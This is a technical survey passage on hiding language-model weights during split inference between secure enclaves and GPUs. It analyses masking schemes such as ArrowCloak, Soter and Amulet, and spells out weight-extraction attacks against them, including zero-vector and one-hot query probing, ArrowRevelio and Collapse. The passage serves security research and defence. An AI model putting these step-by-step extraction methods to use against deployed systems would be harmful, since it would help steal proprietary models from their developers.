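Subtracting Wm requires knowing Wm, and computing it takes the same multiplication that the design was meant to keep out of the secure hardware. As a shortcut, the secure hardware can compute Wm for a few fixed masks at startup and store the masks and results. For each token, it then mixes the masks in fresh random proportions and the results in the same proportions. For LLaMA-3 8B, ten stored masks per layer take about 0.7 megabytes instead of 224, and 0.23 milliseconds instead of 70.

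The random-looking mixtures all lie in the small space that the ten masks span. Suppose there are three entries and a single stored mask, (1, 2, 1), which the secure hardware multiplies by a random number a. The owner sees (x₁ + a, x₂ + 2a, x₃ + a). Doubling the first entry and subtracting the second gives 2x₁ − x₂, which does not depend on a. With ten masks and 14,336 entries, 14,326 independent combinations of the entries are free of the mask.

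The attack in *Vulnerabilities* used this on a design modelled on TransLinkGuard, which gives the open processor the true weights in a secret order. The secure hardware reorders each activation to match, and the mask is there to stop the owner from seeing how. The attack has three steps:

1. The owner sends the all-zero vector a little over ten times. Each reply is pure mask, and together the replies reveal the space of all possible masks.
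2. The owner works out the combinations of entries in which every such mask cancels.
3. The owner sends a vector with a 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere. The mask-free combinations show where the 1 ended up. After 14,336 such queries the owner knows the whole order, and with it the weights.

On a single processor thread, this took about 6.2 minutes for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B and 101 minutes for one layer of a 405-billion-parameter model. All 32 layers of the smaller model would take about 3.3 hours, one after another. The copy scored 82.34% on GSM8K, the same as the original, and ran at 240 tokens a second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the secure hardware.

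The researchers ran the attack on a simulation of the protocol, and it requires an owner who tampers with the inputs. Neither limitation makes the protocol much safer, because the weakness is in the algebra and the owner controls the memory that the inputs pass through. Mixing a random subset of the stored masks each time only increased the number of samples the attacker needed. Storing more masks lengthened the attack in proportion, but a 128-megabyte enclave can hold at most about 56 per layer.

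Some designs try to catch tampering, but the same shortcut undermines them. Soter, by Shen and colleagues, hides test vectors with known answers among the real activations. It builds them all from ten fixed vectors, so an owner can learn to recognize the tests, compute them correctly and alter everything else.

### What fresh masks cost

With a new mask for every token, the secure hardware has to do the full multiplication itself. For LLaMA-3 8B, that means loading a 224-megabyte matrix for each layer and spending more than 70 milliseconds on it. In tests on a server with Intel's SGX, the time to the first token for a 128-token prompt rose from 3.61 seconds with stored masks to 187 seconds with new ones. With eight prompts at once, throughput fell from 18.6 tokens a second to 0.5.

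A device could do this work while idle. It can generate the masks from a short secret seed, so it needs to store only the products Wm, encrypted, in ordinary memory. For LLaMA-3 8B, these are 4,096 four-byte numbers for each of 32 layers, or about half a megabyte per token. The products for 1,000 tokens would take up roughly 0.5 gigabytes and, at the speed of the 128-token test, would take about 24 minutes to prepare. This might suit a phone that answers a few questions a day, but not a machine in constant use.

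### Disguising the weights instead

Designers can also add a mask to the weights. The open processor receives W + R, where R is a random table, and the secure hardware subtracts xR from each result. Zhou and colleagues point out that if every entry of R is independent, computing xR takes as much work as computing xW, so the secure hardware saves no work. Practical schemes hide the weights in simpler ways that take little computation to undo, and attackers have exploited that simplicity.

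ArrowCloak, a masking design from 2025, adds a multiple of one secret vector v to every column of W before shuffling the columns. Earlier schemes only rescaled and shuffled them. With those schemes, an attacker could match each column to the public model by its direction, because fine-tuning barely changes the columns' directions.

Suppose a true column is (3, 1), v is (1, 1), the scale is 2 and the multiple is 5. The open processor holds 2·(3, 1) + 5·(1, 1) = (11, 7). For the input (1, 2) it returns 25. The secure hardware multiplies the input by v to get 3, subtracts 5·3 from 25 to get 10, and halves that to get the correct output, 5. It needs one multiplication by v for the whole table. For the language model BERT, this comes to 0.2% of the arithmetic needed to run the protected layers inside the secure hardware.

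Liu and colleagues, in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, broke the scheme with an attack called ArrowRevelio. Every exposed column contains a multiple of the same vector v, so the columns vary most along v, and a standard matrix decomposition finds that direction. In the example, subtracting the second entry from the first removes v and leaves 11 − 7 = 4, twice the true difference of 2. BERT's columns have 768 entries, so removing v leaves 767 independent combinations. The attacker compares these with the public model's columns to find the best one-to-one matching, then estimates each column's scale and multiple of v by least squares.

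The attack needs no queries to the protected model. Across six pairs of models and tasks, it matched between 99.92% and 100% of the columns. The three classifiers it rebuilt agreed with the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. The attack took 11.5 seconds on BERT. But it assumes that the attacker has the public model the developer started from.

ArrowCloak's developers argued that recovering the weights was as hard as LWE, the problem behind lattice cryptography. They rewrote the scheme's equations in LWE notation, but a proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Their error term was the difference between the public and private weights, and they expected this difference to look Gaussian. Liu and colleagues built a test model in which it was Gaussian, and the attack still matched 99.91% of the columns.

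A natural repair is to use many secret vectors instead of one. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT with a two-way sentiment test:

| Secret vectors | Arithmetic left for the secure hardware | Columns matched | Copy agrees with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 100% | 99.54% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 100% | 95.53% |
| 128 | 25% | 100% | 90.02% |
| 256 | 50% | 100% | 74.43% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.98% | 48.05% |

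The second column compares the secure hardware's arithmetic with the amount needed to run all the protected layers inside it. The attacker's copy falls to the level of guessing only when the two amounts are equal. Fine-tuning, which the attacker did not do, might well have improved the copies in the middle rows.

#### An attack on the whole family

Zhou and colleagues showed that seven published schemes, including ArrowCloak and Soter, combine the same four operations on the weights. They alter a few entries, add a mask built from a few vectors, rescale the columns and shuffle them. The researchers' attack, Collapse, works against all four at once.

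When secure hardware changes its secrets regularly as a precaution, the owner sees the same weights under several disguises. Collapse exploits this and needs at least four disguises. It first works out which columns correspond across two disguises. If two groups of columns come from the same true columns, together they span fewer independent directions than two unrelated groups would. It then compares different groups of columns to find the directions that keep recurring, which are those of the masks, and removes them. Finally, it uses the public model to help restore the column order and sizes, and fine-tunes on less than 1% of the original training data.

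Averaged over ten combinations of model and task, the copies scored between 89.97% and 90.63%, depending on the scheme. An attacker with the undisguised weights and the same data scored 91.11%, and one with only the public model scored 62.51%. Zhou and colleagues ran each combination once, but the gap of about 28 points between the copies and the public-model attack is far too large to be due to chance. They conclude that changing the secrets more often can make theft easier.

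Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise in which each exposed column mixes two true columns and the rows are mixed as well. It takes about as long to run as ArrowCloak, and Collapse copies of models protected this way averaged 62.23%, about the same as an attacker with only the public model. But for one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the copy scored 66.94% on the sentiment test, against 51.17% without the disguised weights, so those weights still seem to have leaked some information. They tested the disguise only against the existing version of Collapse and don't claim it would withstand an attack designed for it.

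### Amulet and the limits of its proof

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, use dense random matrices as the disguise and avoid the cost of undoing them at each layer. The secure hardware replaces each weight table W with Q⁻¹WS, where Q and S are secret random matrices, and turns the input X into PXQ. The open processor multiplies the two:

(PXQ)(Q⁻¹WS) = P(XW)S

Q cancels, and the result is the true output masked by P and S. The next layer's weights begin with S⁻¹, so they work directly on the masked output, and the secure hardware doesn't need to remove the masks between layers. For an example with single numbers and no P, suppose x = 3, w = 2, Q = 5 and S = 7. The open processor receives 3·5 = 15, holds the weight 2·7/5 = 2.8 and computes 15·2.8 = 42, which is the true output, 6, multiplied by S.

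The secure hardware acts only twice, to mask the input and to recover the answer. For the nonlinear steps, the processor outside the secure hardware replaces the random matrices with shuffles, which don't change the results, and then restores the matrices.

Amulet did not change the top answer of any of the 12 models tested. It computes with ordinary decimal numbers, so small errors build up, and they reached 0.017 in the outputs of the largest GPT-2 model. An extra normalization step cut them to below 0.000001. On a laptop, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model on the GPU, but was 8 to 9 times as fast as running everything inside the enclave. Storage grew up to threefold, from 223 to 677 megabytes for one image classifier.

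Mao and colleagues offer a proof that what the owner sees of any one layer carries no information about that layer's weights, however many queries the owner makes. This is a much stronger guarantee than ArrowCloak's developers offered, but the proof has gaps.

It assumes that the secret matrices are uniformly random among all invertible matrices. No such distribution exists for real numbers, and the implementation draws the entries between −1 and 1. Some information then leaks, because the size of the disguised weights depends on the size of the originals. For example, doubling every weight in a layer would double the disguised weights.

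The theorems also treat layers one at a time, and Mao and colleagues rely on a general composition argument for the whole model. But neighbouring layers share secrets. A transformer's residual connection adds an attention layer's result to its input, so both must carry the same disguise N. The owner can multiply two of the layer's disguised tables together and get

N⁻¹(VO)N

where V and O are the true tables that produce the layer's values and its output. This product has the same eigenvalues as VO, which are the factors by which VO stretches certain directions. The owner therefore learns exact facts about the weights, though not the weights themselves. Someone with the public version of the model could use such facts to narrow down N.

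The nonlinear steps look like a bigger problem for language models. After each normalization, the open processor holds the true normalized activations in shuffled order. GELU needs the true value as its argument, so the open processor also holds the true activations at that step, shuffled among rescaled copies. Li and colleagues recovered GPT-2's weights from shuffled activations, and a version of their attack may work here.

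Mao and colleagues explicitly leave out attacks that train a copy on final answers and attacks that read the enclave's secrets through its physical behaviour.

### Changing the weights over time

Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, use a similar cancellation without secure hardware. In their setting, many participants train and run a model together over the internet, and each holds only a few consecutive layers. A thief could leave and rejoin under new identities until they had collected every layer.

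To prevent this, the participants on either side of a boundary regularly change their weights. The one before the boundary generates a random invertible matrix T and multiplies its outgoing weights by T, and the one after it multiplies its incoming weights by T⁻¹. Both then discard T. The model still computes the same function, but pieces collected at different times no longer work together.

Suppose the outgoing weight is 6 and the incoming weight is 2, so the pair multiplies its input by 12. A change with T = 3 makes them 18 and 2/3, and a later one with T = 5 makes them 90 and 2/15, but each pair still multiplies to 12. A thief who combines the 18 from the earlier time with the 2/15 from the later one gets 2.4. To correct this, they need the second T, which is 5 here. In a real model the missing factor is a matrix, with about 800,000 entries for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

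Long and colleagues use mainly orthogonal matrices as masks, which preserve lengths and so don't magnify rounding errors. After 10,000 mask changes at 32-bit precision, the perplexity of Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B had moved by less than 0.01. With a new mask every 30 seconds, running the model took 3% longer and used 10% more GPU memory.

At that pace, 10,000 changes take about three and a half days, and each one rounds the stored weights again. If the errors have random signs, 10,000 of them add up to about 100 times one error. A 32-bit number has a relative rounding error of at most 0.00000006, so the total stays at a few parts per million. The standard 16-bit format has a relative error of up to 0.0005, which would grow to about 5%. Low precision therefore brings back the distortion that the method was supposed to avoid. Long and colleagues describe ways to limit its growth.

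A thief can also train mismatched pieces to fit together. In the experiments, this took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train the model from scratch. The researchers work at Pluralis, a company that builds such shared training systems. Pluralis' *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* sets a higher goal, that extraction should take more computation than training. Extraction at 60% falls short of that goal, although the computation required would still deter anyone who couldn't afford most of a training run.

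The method would not help on a split device, because the owner holds the layers after the boundary and can compare their weights before and after a change. In the example, the incoming weight goes from 2/3 to 2/15, and the ratio is 5, the missing factor. With matrices, the owner can solve a linear system for T.

### What the developer pays instead

All of these methods leave accuracy almost unchanged, because the mask that the secure hardware or the neighbouring layer adds is later cancelled. They differ in how much computation the cancellation takes and in how much information leaks despite the mask.

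Zhou and colleagues found that one block of BERT took 923 milliseconds to process a 768-token input with ArrowCloak. Computation on the GPU took 6 milliseconds of that, moving data between the GPU and the enclave took 390, and restoring the results inside the enclave took 461. Their prototype ran Python in the enclave, so a careful implementation would be faster, but the GPU would probably still spend most of its time waiting.

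Amulet avoids most of that traffic, but its shuffled activations make its secrecy doubtful for language models. The argument for secrecy is soundest when the masks are fresh and the weights never leave the enclave, because a uniformly random mask in whole-number arithmetic reveals nothing about an activation. Fresh masks save time only if the device has prepared them in advance. Otherwise the enclave does the same multiplication it would have done without the GPU.
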